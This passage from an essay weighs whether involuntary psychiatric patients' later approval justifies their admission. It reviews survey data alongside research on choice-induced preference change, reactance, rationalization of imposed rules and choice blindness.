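The researchers also questioned the patients who hadn't regained capacity. Of the 49 who could answer, 20 approved, or 41 percent. In the two groups combined, 49 of 84 patients approved, or 58 percent, which is close to the European result. The unusual figure of 83 percent therefore comes from dividing the patients by capacity, and it depends heavily on how the researchers decided who had capacity.

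Their test covered the abilities to understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to oneself, reason with it, and express a choice. Appreciation is difficult because a patient may be able to repeat everything the doctor told her about schizophrenia and still insist that she doesn't have it. Owen (2013) compared psychiatric patients with patients on medical wards and found that, among those who understood the information well, judgments of capacity depended more on appreciation in the psychiatric group and more on reasoning in the medical group.

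A psychiatric patient will probably fail the test if she keeps denying that she is ill, and has a much better chance of passing if she accepts it. Patients who accept that they were ill are also the most likely to think the doctors were right to treat them. The test will therefore tend to sort patients partly by whether they agree with their doctors, which probably explains some of the 83 percent approval. It can't explain all of it, because a person can accept a diagnosis and still think being hospitalized was a mistake, and six of the 35 didn't approve.

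A small Danish study has the opposite result and a similar problem. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia at discharge. Doctors had admitted them because they were psychotic and likely to deteriorate, though none was an immediate danger to anyone. These are the patients Stone most wanted the law to cover. None of them thought the admission wholly necessary or saw it as an act of care, and they believed support at home could have prevented it. Some said they had improved, but they credited good conversations with staff and other patients.

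The nine Danes also denied having been psychotic, and said they had been angry, stressed or perfectly well. A psychiatrist will say that these denials are symptoms of the illness, and he may be right about some of them. But if he discounts the Danes' views because they reject their diagnosis, he can't treat the Londoners' agreement as independent confirmation, since he recognises their capacity partly because they accept theirs.

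### Why the figures differ so much

A review of 18 studies found that between 33 and 81 percent of involuntary patients thought afterwards that their admission was justified or their treatment had helped. Priebe and colleagues say that the rate varied with the wording of the question and the time since admission. The range also combines two opinions, since a treatment can help a patient even if forcing it on him was unjustified.

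The effect of wording is clearest when researchers ask the same people several questions. Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu (2023), in *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, interviewed 131 involuntary patients at discharge from two South African hospitals. Sixty-two percent said their stay had been necessary and 58 percent were relieved about the admission, but only 37 percent were pleased about it, and 41 percent said they were angry. Depending on the question chosen, this sample could support a report that most patients come to approve or that most do not.

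Shozi and colleagues also found that 69 percent of patients with good insight into their illness felt relieved, against 40 percent of those with poor insight. They measured insight with a questionnaire that includes an item on whether the patient's stay in hospital was necessary. So patients who approved of their stay automatically scored higher for insight, much as agreeing with the doctors helps a patient pass a test of capacity.

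A single rating can also combine conflicting views. Katsakou and colleagues asked former patients why their admission had been right or wrong. Some said coercion had been necessary because they couldn't recognise that they needed help while acutely ill. Others thought gentler measures would have been enough, and felt that the hospital had become a permanent threat to their independence. A third, ambivalent group agreed that they had needed treatment and that the hospital had prevented something worse, but thought a short voluntary stay or help at home might have done as well. On a scale from 0 to 10 they might choose a 6, and the researchers would count them as approving, even though they think the compulsion, which is what needs justifying, may have been unnecessary.

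In *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia* (2020), Plahouras, Mehta and colleagues found the same division across 18 interview studies with 401 patients, many of whom lived at home under treatment orders. Patients recognised some benefit in 12 of the studies, and one said the order "showed somebody cared". Resentment at what they had lost also appeared in 12 studies, and several patients compared the treatment to being in jail.

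Where later approval is common, many of the patients who approve may never have objected. In the Norwegian study of 1,232 involuntary admissions, Hustoft and colleagues found that 29.7 percent of the patients had told staff at intake that they wanted to be admitted. Doctors may have used compulsion for some of these patients as a precaution, or without asking them properly. If these patients later approve, they haven't changed their minds, and the admission hardly overrode their wishes.

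If 30 percent of the patients in the ten countries had likewise wanted to be in hospital from the start, and none of them changed their minds, a little under half of the remaining patients would have to have come to approve for the overall figure to reach 63 percent. This is only an illustration, because wanting to go into hospital isn't quite the same as thinking it right. But it gives a figure much nearer to the two in five of the early American studies, which included only people who had started out opposed or doubtful.

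Hustoft and colleagues cite another Norwegian study in which 41 percent of involuntary patients believed they were in hospital voluntarily. If such a patient tells an interviewer that his admission was right, he may mean only that he was right to go.

Approval also changes over time, but the pattern isn't simple. In Europe it rose from 55 to 63 percent between the first month and the third, as one would expect if acute illness had been clouding some patients' judgment. Priebe and colleagues report that it rose from 45 to 50 percent over the same period in 20 English hospitals. The 40 percent found in England after a year might mean that approval fades as the memory of being ill recedes. However, the researchers had lost touch with about half the patients by then, so the lower figure may only reflect which patients they could still reach.

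Where the interview takes place can also affect the answer. Patients in several of these studies spoke to researchers at discharge, when they may have thought that the wrong answer would delay it, and 11 percent of the Europeans interviewed at three months were still in hospital. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* (Silva, Bachelard and colleagues, 2023) describes a "coercive shadow", in which patients accept treatment because they fear that staff will force it on them if they refuse. The same fear could make them agree afterwards that the treatment had been right. Researchers usually promise confidentiality and explain that they don't work for the ward, but a patient who has just spent a month on a locked ward has some reason to be careful.

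People's circumstances don't predict their answers consistently. Europeans who lived alone were less likely to approve of their admission, but in the English one-year study they were more likely to. The finding from the English study most relevant to practice is that patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to call the admission justified a year later. This might mean that kind treatment early on leads patients to approve, or that some people are easily satisfied both times.

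### Whether the treatment earned the approval

Even if researchers had traced every patient, everyone had answered candidly, and 63 percent had said the admission was right, this wouldn't show that the hospital had earned their approval. Nobody would know what the same patients would have said if doctors had let them go home.

Many acute episodes subside in time with or without a hospital stay, so patients sent home in much the same state might have approved of that decision just as often. The European and English results don't rule this out. If it is true, the patients in these studies may, like Howard's Stevie, have been glad either way, and their approval would be no reason to have kept them.

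Beck and Golowka observed that the patients who came to approve of their treatment were the ones who had improved, but this has several possible explanations. The treatment may have made them better, and they may have recognised it. They may have got better by themselves and credited the hospital. Or the staff may have been readier to see improvement in patients who agreed with them. Large benefits alone can't explain the approval either. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2011), in *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes*, followed patients for a year after involuntary admission and found that on average they made only limited gains in health and social life.

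Voluntary patients are of limited use as a comparison group because, unlike involuntary patients, they agreed to be admitted. CRD, a British centre that appraises medical reviews, assessed a review comparing the two groups and reported that involuntary patients had worse outcomes for suicide, social functioning and satisfaction with treatment. It added that the underlying studies were too poor to judge how reliable this finding was. Even good studies would not show whether compulsion had caused the worse outcomes or whether doctors had compelled patients who were already in more trouble.

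Priebe and colleagues think that ethical and practical obstacles may rule out a randomised trial of detention, and suggest comparing places with different laws and practices instead. In their own comparison, approval at three months ranged from 46 to 86 percent across countries, and the differences remained after they allowed for diagnosis, symptoms and living situation. They also scored each country's law on seven protections for patients. The ranking by protections somewhat resembled the ranking by approval, with Slovakia and Germany near the top of both and England at the bottom. This would fit the idea that fair procedures earn approval, but they call any such interpretation speculative, because patients in some countries may just be more inclined to give favourable ratings, and many of the differences didn't fit the pattern.

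In all of these surveys, the interviewers spoke only to people who had been admitted. Researchers could get closer to the missing comparison by also following patients who were sent home. Some doctors commit patients more readily than others, so whether a borderline patient is admitted may depend on who is on duty. Researchers could ask both groups, three months later, whether the doctor had decided rightly.

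## How people come to favour what they chose

Suppose that comparison showed that patients whom doctors had sent home approved of the decision just as often as patients whom doctors had admitted. Many psychologists would not be surprised, because they have argued since the 1950s that people adjust their opinions to suit what has already happened. Most of their experiments concern people's own choices, so they bear only indirectly on overrides, where somebody else chooses. But the experiments are the best-known evidence that approval can grow without anyone learning anything, and psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to tell that kind of approval from approval that comes from learning something.

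### Why a hard choice should change opinions

The American psychologist Leon Festinger set out his theory of cognitive dissonance in a 1957 book. He held that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done, so they try to remove the conflict. A smoker who knows that smoking may kill him could quit. If he finds that too hard, he can decide that the research is weak, or that quitting would only make him fat.

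Choosing between similarly attractive options can produce the same discomfort. Suppose Clara likes two flats about equally, one quiet and one nearer her work, and takes the quiet one. Every fault of the quiet flat and every merit of the other now conflicts with her choice. She can't easily get out of the lease, but she can come to think that quiet matters more than she had realised and that the other flat's kitchen was too small. If the other flat had been plainly worse, she would have felt little discomfort. The theory therefore predicts that after a hard choice people will like what they chose more than they did before, and what they rejected less.

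Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, had already tested this prediction in 1956. He asked women to rate household goods, such as toasters and coffee makers. He then let each woman choose one of two goods to keep, often two that she had rated close together, and asked her to rate all the goods again. Psychologists have since repeated this procedure, known as the free-choice paradigm, with posters, holidays, food and many other things.

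They measure the result by adding the chosen item's rise to the rejected item's fall. If C₁ and C₂ are the first and second ratings of the chosen item, and R₁ and R₂ are those of the rejected one, then

spread = (C₂ − C₁) + (R₁ − R₂).

A woman who first rates a toaster and a coffee maker 5 each, takes the toaster, and then rates it 6 and the coffee maker 4 has a spread of (6 − 5) + (5 − 4) = 2. If she had rated both 6 the second time, her spread would be 0, because her liking for both would have risen equally. Psychologists call a positive average spread across many people the spreading of alternatives. Lee and Holyoak (2023) describe dissonance reduction as the common explanation for it. Another is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people work out what they like partly by noticing what they have chosen, without feeling any discomfort.

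### A spread without a change of mind

For about fifty years, most psychologists took the spread in ratings between chosen and rejected options as proof that choosing changes what people like. Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this spread can appear even when nobody's preferences have changed, because ratings are imprecise and choices reveal more about what people already liked.

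For example, suppose that 100 people each rate two posters 6 out of 10. Each person actually likes one poster at 7 and the other at 5, but the first rating was too rough to show it. These likings never change. When asked to choose one, 80 people take the poster they prefer, and 20 take the other because they are hurried or distracted. Everyone then rates the posters again, and this time the rating errors average out.

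| | People | Chosen poster, first and second rating | Rejected poster, first and second rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the poster they preferred | 80 | 6, then 7 | 6, then 5 | +2 |
| Took the other poster | 20 | 6, then 5 | 6, then 7 | −2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6, then 6.6 | 6, then 5.4 | +1.2 |

The spread depends entirely on how much the choices reveal about people's preferences, but a psychologist who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that people had talked themselves into their choices. If people had chosen by tossing a coin, 50 would have had a spread of +2 and 50 a spread of −2, averaging zero. The problem is closely related to the regression to the mean that Kane and his colleagues warned about.

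Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom on four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The experimenters took three items that a child liked about equally, let the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected one against the third. Children picked the rejected item only 37 percent of the time, and the experimenters inferred that rejecting it had made them like it less. But children whose preferences never changed should pick it about a third of the time. If a child chooses A over B, the child's order of preference among A, B and C must be ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of those three.

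Many researchers had tried to guard against such errors with a control group that rated everything twice and made no choice. But about a quarter of people choose the item they had rated lower, and researchers usually left these people out of the group that chose. They couldn't do the same in the control group, because they couldn't tell who would have chosen the lower-rated item. The comparison was therefore biased towards finding that choosing had changed people's ratings.

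To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had 80 students at the University of Chicago rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the two prints they had first placed seventh and ninth. Half of the students chose between the two rankings, and the other half chose after the second. Among students who chose between the rankings, the two prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. Among those who chose afterwards, and didn't know during the rankings that they would have to choose, the prints moved apart by 1.75 places, which was not significantly less and couldn't have been caused by the choice.

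Chen and Risen then analysed the same data in the traditional way. They dropped the choosers who had picked their ninth-placed print and compared the remaining 28 with all 40 students who chose last. The seventh-placed print had gained 1.36 places on the ninth in the first group and none in the second. The difference was statistically significant, so a researcher using the old method would have reported that choosing changes preferences.

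The students in this experiment made a dozen choices but expected to receive only one of the posters they chose, so they may have had little to rationalize. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen promised 100 students the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but if it is real, choosing produced about half of the first group's spread and the artefact the rest.

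Chen and Risen also offered a proof that stable preferences must produce a spread whenever ratings are imperfect and choices partly reflect preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is wrong as stated but recovered part of it. Their correction does little to support the older experiments, since the Chicago students produced a spread before choosing whether or not the theorem holds. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) also casts doubt on those experiments, because its computer simulations produced the same pattern in people with fixed preferences.

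### What remains after the correction

Researchers have removed the artefact in two main ways. One, following Chen and Risen, is to measure the spread among people who choose last and subtract it from the spread among people who choose first. The other is to make the choice uninformative. Sharot and colleagues (2010) used a blind choice, in which people pick an option without being able to tell what it is and learn afterwards what they picked. Their preferences can't have guided the choice, so any later increase in their liking for the item must come from having picked it, or from believing they had. Johansson and colleagues (2013) got a similar result by misleading people about which option they had chosen.

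Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined just over 40 experiments of this kind and found that choosing changes preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations. This means the average person who had chosen moved further than about 66 percent of the comparison group, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Psychologists usually call an effect of this size small to medium.

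This estimate may still be too high. The experiments had about 50 participants each, or about 2,200 in total, and journals are more likely to publish small experiments that find an effect. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large, preregistered online experiment on risky decisions (the researchers fixed their analysis in advance) that found no effect of mere choice. The two results don't necessarily conflict. People may have fairly firm views about how much a gamble is worth, but they can easily persuade themselves that a Monet is a little nicer than a Van Gogh.

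Even if the effect is real, it may not be rationalization. Some researchers think that preferences change while people are still deciding, because comparing two close options makes them notice features they had overlooked. Clara may have realised how much she valued quiet only when she had to weigh it against a shorter journey to work. If so, her second opinion of the flat is better informed than her first, and nobody should discount it. A spread alone can't show whether she discovered her preference this way or rationalized her choice afterwards.

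The evidence on how long the change lasts is thinner. Sharot and other colleagues (2012) asked people to rate holiday destinations before choosing between them, straight afterwards, and again two and a half to three years later. The shift was still detectable at the end, but only where people had made the choices themselves. Coppin and colleagues (2012), in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, found that shifts in people's liking for smells lasted a week, even when people had forgotten what they chose. But the artefact would also produce a lasting spread, since a preference that was there all along will still be there a week later. Salti and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, controlled for the artefact and found that the change was closely tied to remembering the choice.

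These experiments used options that people had rated almost equally, so a small influence could change which one they preferred. None of the experiments turned a strong dislike into a liking. A patient who says "definitely no" to hospital and a month later says that she needed it has changed her view much more, unless she was far less certain than her first answer suggested.

### Writing against one's own view

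Psychologists also tested dissonance by getting people to argue for something they didn't believe. Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students do a very dull task and paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next student that it was enjoyable. Those who got one dollar later rated the task more highly than those who got twenty. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that twenty dollars was enough to explain the lie, but that those paid one dollar could make sense of it only by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

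Later researchers varied how much choice people had, instead of how much they were paid. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that the students could refuse or simply told them to begin. They expected students who felt free to refuse to shift towards the view they had argued, because those students had no excuse for writing it. In a 1983 experiment of this type, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations, but they had only ten people in each group.

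Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the induced-compliance experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, one group wrote arguments for a large rise in tuition fees after an experimenter reminded them that they could refuse, and signed a form acknowledging that they could. A second group was told to write arguments for the rise. A third, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone then rated the fee rise from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour), and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

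| | How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | Attitude to the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder worked, in that students who heard it felt much freer. But their attitudes were no more favourable than those of students who had simply followed instructions. Writing the arguments did have an effect, of about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with writing about something else. (Even the third group moved up by half a point, perhaps because they had started at 1.6 on average and had little room to move down.)

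Vaidis and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Festinger. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the others, as Festinger would have expected, and one could argue that inconsistency alone changed their attitudes. However, those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the fee rise, which is hard to explain if discomfort drives the change. The simplest alternative explanation is that people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy find some of those reasons fairly good.

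Defenders of the theory replied that the experiment had not tested it properly. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who followed instructions rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of group. Among students who had argued against their own view, only those who reported a high degree of freedom brought their attitudes into line with their essays.

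The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They found nine earlier studies that had reported support for the theory although the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer. They also noted that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student who fiercely opposes higher fees may both resent having to defend them and refuse to change their mind afterwards, without one causing the other. This is a good reply, but a sharper contrast between freedom and compulsion might still have shown an effect.

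The team's most damaging evidence comes from 104 earlier experiments that used the essay method. The median group size was 13.5 people. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology would take about 86 people per group, and no experiment had that many. None was preregistered. With such small groups, most experiments should have failed to find an effect of that size, so a long run of successes suggests that many failures went unpublished.

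In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues reported that a small group who expected a flood became more fervent when it didn't come. In 2025, the historian Thomas Kelly drew on archival papers behind the book to argue that the members soon abandoned their beliefs, and that the researchers who had joined them under cover had interfered with the group. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, discusses new archival work on the book alongside studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is another team's published plan to test whether the replication's results vary by culture.

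### The patient who didn't choose

FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, describes how Brehm, Cooper and others came to hold that dissonance changes attitudes only when people choose freely. On this view, someone who can say "they made me do it" has nothing to explain away. A person whose choice is overridden has that excuse. The woman in the opening case still says that other people made the decision, so on the standard theory she has no reason to talk herself into approving of it.

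The theory might even predict the opposite. Her one choice that night was to refuse. If she found that choice hard, she should afterwards have viewed going home more favourably and the hospital less favourably. Any later approval would have had to overcome that shift.

Among the patients in Gardner and colleagues' study who denied needing hospital, those who had gone in voluntarily changed their minds more often. Dissonance could more plausibly explain this difference. Agreeing to go into hospital conflicts with believing that one doesn't need it, and changing the belief removes the conflict. But Chen and Risen's objection applies here too. People who agree to go in are probably less sure than they sound, so the patients' agreement may have revealed an opinion they admitted only later.

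If Vaidis and colleagues are right that freedom makes little difference, compulsion gives less protection against this sort of change than the standard theory implies. Students who wrote on instruction changed their views as much as those who felt free to refuse. Staff on a ward may ask a patient to explain why she needs her medication, and she may give the reasons they want so that she can go home sooner. She might then come to believe some of them. Judging by the experiment, the effect would be modest, since the students' views shifted only about half a point more than those of students who wrote about something else, and they were still firmly against the fee rise. But they wrote for only five minutes, and a patient may have to give such reasons every day for weeks.

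People also reconcile themselves to things that others imposed on them, and dissonance over a choice can't explain that, because they neither chose those things nor argued for them. Dissonance explains the doctor's later approval better than the patient's. He had to decide whether to hold her or let her go. If the case was borderline, he made exactly the kind of choice that people come to favour afterwards, and months later he may be surer that he was right than he was when he signed the order.

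## How people react to what others chose for them

A patient whose doctors admit her against her will has made no choice that she needs to defend, but she may still change her mind for reasons unrelated to what the hospital did for her. Psychologists describe two such changes. She may rationalize the admission, coming to favour it because it has happened and not because of anything she has learned about it. Or she may experience reactance, resenting the restriction itself and wanting her freedom more than before.

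### Wanting what someone took away

Jack Brehm, who had run the free-choice experiment with household goods, set out the theory of reactance in a 1966 book. He held that people are motivated to restore a freedom when somebody restricts it, and that they often value it more once it is under threat. *We're all in this together*, a paper on pandemic rules, explains that, according to the theory, reactance is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person and when the threat to it is greater. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an experiment that Brehm and three colleagues also published in 1966. People rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't have it as a gift and had to choose another one, even though they had learned nothing new about the music.

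Reactance can also spread to things that nobody has restricted. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) studied Germans and Americans and found that reactance to the idea of compulsory Covid-19 vaccination could make people less willing to have a flu vaccination or follow other protective measures. Similarly, a patient forced to take a drug in hospital may later refuse help she would otherwise have accepted.

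Reactance lowers later approval, but it isn't a better guide than approval to whether the override was justified. A man who craves cigarettes more because his wife hid them hasn't learned that smoking is good for him. Some of the anger people feel at being overridden, like the contentment others feel, may have little to do with the merits of the decision.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Research on rationalization seems to predict that people will come to accept a restriction, while research on reactance seems to predict that they will resist it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suggested that people accept restrictions that are certain and resist those that aren't. They noticed that studies of rationalization mostly concern things that have already happened or definitely will, whereas people in reactance studies usually have some way round the restriction. For example, someone who can't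 have a record as a gift can still buy it in a shop.

To test this, they had 76 students read that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

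Students who thought the law was certain to take effect approved of it more than students who had read only the experts' conclusion, and those who thought it was uncertain approved of it less. Nearly all of the difference came from students who drove often, among whom certainty raised approval by about as much as uncertainty lowered it. Students who seldom drove showed neither reaction, presumably because they had little to lose.

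Laurin and colleagues ran another experiment, with 258 Americans, to test whether this result arose only because a law that is sure to pass sounds like a good one, since nobody seems to oppose it. Half of them read about a ban on using a phone while driving in the United States, and half about the same ban in India. If people were only inferring that a certain ban must be sensible, they should have done so for both countries, but only the American ban had an effect. People who thought it was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, and people who thought it might fail said that it mattered more. It made no difference whether the chance of failure was reasonable or quite small.

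These experiments were small, with about 25 to 32 people in each group, and some differences in the first were only marginally significant. The participants also only imagined living under a rule.

If the finding holds for overrides, opinions could change with the paperwork. Suppose a court will decide on Friday whether a hospital may go on holding a patient. Until then she has a chance of getting out, and she may dwell on everything she is missing. If the judge rules against her, she may feel better about the ward by Friday evening, although her illness and her treatment are the same as they were that morning. (A judge's ruling is also some evidence that the doctors were right, so in a real case she might be both rationalizing and learning.)

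### Being stuck with a photograph

Even when people choose something for themselves, it matters whether they can still change it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to take and print black-and-white photographs. Each student made two prints and gave one up, supposedly for the project's files in England. Some students heard that the experimenter would post the print straight away and that they could never swap it for the one they had kept. Others heard that she would hold it for a few days in case they changed their minds.

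About three days later, the students who couldn't swap had grown fonder of their own print, relative to the other one, than the students who could. The gap was much the same a week after that, when nobody could swap any longer. Only one student ever asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert excluded that student, so swapping itself doesn't explain the gap. They also asked 30 other students to predict how they would feel, and these students expected the option to swap to make no difference.

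The students in this experiment knew before choosing whether the choice was final, so those who couldn't go back may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert removed that possibility in a second experiment with art posters. Students ranked nine posters, chose to take home either their third- or fourth-ranked poster, and only then learned whether they could exchange it during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, the students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, while the others ranked theirs the same. The artefact that Chen and Risen identified can't easily explain this, because both groups chose in the same way, so it should have affected them equally. But only 25 students in the first experiment and 29 in the second reported their actual feelings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

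Gilbert and Ebert think that people first try to change what they don't like, and start looking for its good points only when they can't. They quote Adam Smith, who thought that everyone eventually gets used to "whatever becomes their permanent situation". A buyer who can still return a car keeps noticing how cramped it is, while a buyer who can't return it decides that it feels like a space capsule. People don't expect this, so they often ask for the arrangement that will please them less. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 students, about two thirds said they would rather be in the group that could exchange their poster.

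Suppose two mothers each refuse to let their daughter give up the piano. One says they will discuss it again at Christmas, and the other says the matter is closed until her daughter is eighteen. If people are also more satisfied with what others chose for them when the choice is final, the second girl may well sound more contented by the spring, because the first still has a reason to dwell on what she hates about practising. Judging the mothers by their daughters' contentment would then favour the one who left her daughter less freedom.

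The Harvard students had picked their prints and posters themselves, so applying the result to choices made by others is an extrapolation. But the speed-limit experiment suggests that certainty has a similar effect on restrictions people did not choose for themselves.

### When a rule takes effect

Kristin Laurin, who led the speed-limit study, later asked whether people's opinions change when a real policy starts. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) compared opinions just before and just after three political changes that everyone already knew were coming. If only certainty mattered, opinions should have shifted little when the changes took effect.

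San Francisco began banning the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin found residents through Facebook and surveyed 29 just before the ban and 50 the following week. The later group viewed the ban more favorably. But the two groups were small and made up of different people, so this is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

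Her study of smokers in Ontario was better designed. In 2015 the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant and bar patios. Before the ban, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places. Laurin then surveyed 127 of them again two days before the law came into force, and another 121 two days after. The first group gave much the same estimates as before. The second group now said they had done less of their smoking in the places where it was now banned. Laurin thinks they had adjusted their memories so that the law would seem to affect them less. Some may instead have been embarrassed to admit to a habit that had become illegal.

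Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, in mid-January 2017, and in the three days after his inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more favourable to him as had become less favourable, even among those who had wanted another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly on the day.

Perhaps the president's term had started better than people had feared. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* explains that Laurin tested this by asking people whether they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of him. Opinions of him improved whether or not they had. This weakens that explanation, but people aren't always aware of what has influenced them, and three days of ceremony and news coverage might improve someone's opinion without teaching them any fact they could name.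 The number of people whose opinions improved also doesn't show how much they improved. Someone who went from loathing the president to disliking him strongly would count as more favourable.

Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm have since found the same pattern on a larger scale, and they explain it differently. *Why people reject new rules* (Technical University of Munich, 2025) describes their representative surveys on workplace smoking bans in Europe, stricter speed limits in the Netherlands and seat-belt laws in the United States. They then ran experiments in which half of the participants judged a rule that was about to start, such as a vaccine mandate or a tax on meat, and the other half judged the same rule after reading that it had been in force for a year. In both the surveys and the experiments, people objected much more strongly to rules that had not yet started.

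Granulo and his colleagues think that an upcoming rule makes people focus on what they will lose, and that once it is in place they notice more of what society gains. Consistent with this, people who thought the rule was already in place focused less on what they personally would lose, and describing the social benefits beforehand made people less inclined to reject it.

If this is correct, later approval of a rule may be the fairer opinion, because it takes account of benefits that people had overlooked, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as rationalization. But the participants in the experiments had only read that a year had passed, so their more favourable opinion can't have come from living under the rule, though some may have reasoned that a rule that lasts a year can't be too bad. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* adds that the research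 did not account for how much people trusted their government. People who distrust the authorities may go on noticing a rule's drawbacks, and the same could be true of patients who distrust their doctors.

The explanation also fits public rules better than paternalistic ones. Dworkin's seat-belt driver may come to appreciate that fewer people die on the roads, which gives him a reason to support the law apart from his own good. A patient alone on a ward can come to appreciate only benefits to herself.

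### Defending a choice one never made

People usually know when someone has overridden their choice. An intervener who could hide the override might avoid reactance altogether, and might even get the person to defend the outcome as their own choice. Psychologists have produced something like this in the laboratory.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps on the spot, or 13 percent. Including swaps they reported only afterwards, they caught no more than 26 percent. They were no better at catching the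 swaps when the two faces looked quite different.

Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. People sounded as confident explaining a choice they hadn't made as explaining a real one, and they gave as much detail. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman explained that they liked dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted the face they had actually chosen, so the original preference had not always disappeared.

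The effect extends beyond faces to moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of the moral opinions people had just given. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. People misled in this way may also come to like the swapped-in option more. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that this can happen within seconds.

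Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences. So what people think of an outcome depends partly on whether they believe they reached it the way they intended.

Other researchers doubt that people are this blind to swaps, because participants who notice one may say nothing out of politeness or because they assume it is part of the experiment. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his first study had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested for it by running the experiment on a computer, measuring pupil size, and asking participants afterwards to identify the trials where they had seen the wrong picture.

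In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between colour photographs and saw the wrong one eight times. They objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 92 percent when the researchers also asked them afterwards. Ten people said nothing at the time but later correctly picked out nearly seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention, as pupils tend to when someone is surprised. In the second experiment, 23 people judged black-and-white faces, and their memories were much less reliable.

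| What the experimenters swapped | Swaps noticed aloud at the time | Including those people reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, by card trick | 13% | 26% at most |
| Decisions about identifying people | 19% | 61% |
| Colour photographs, on a computer | 56% | 92% |
| Faces, on a computer | 60% | 72% |

The figures for identification come from *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, in which 119 people each faced two swaps. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Grassi and colleagues used no sleight of hand, showed each wrong picture for five seconds, and made eight swaps instead of two or three. A person who has seen the trick once is more likely to look out for it. But the table suggests that people noticed many of the swaps they seemed to miss and didn't say so. In the computer experiment with faces, about a quarter of the swaps still went unreported,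 so people probably did miss some.

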